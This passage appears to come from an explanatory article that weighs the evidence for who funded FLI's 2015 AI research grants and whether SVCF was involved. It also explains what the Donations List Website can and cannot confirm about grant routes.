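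FLI awarded its first research grants in 2015. When Grace announced the AI Impacts grant, she named Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy as the programme's backers, but this does not establish who legally paid the winners. Researchers often name the payer and a grant number in their papers' acknowledgements, so an acknowledgement that names an SVCF fund would be direct evidence. Without one, SVCF's involvement in the 2015 programme is unsupported.

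### What a donations database can add

The Donations List Website, a database run by Vipul Naik, collects gifts from lists published by many funders and recipients. It makes grants easier to find and can help when a funder has since changed its page. But an entry copied from SFF's list adds no new evidence, including about the route the money took. An entry would strengthen a match only if it drew on a separate source, such as a donor's own statement that a gift to MIRI came from an account at SVCF.
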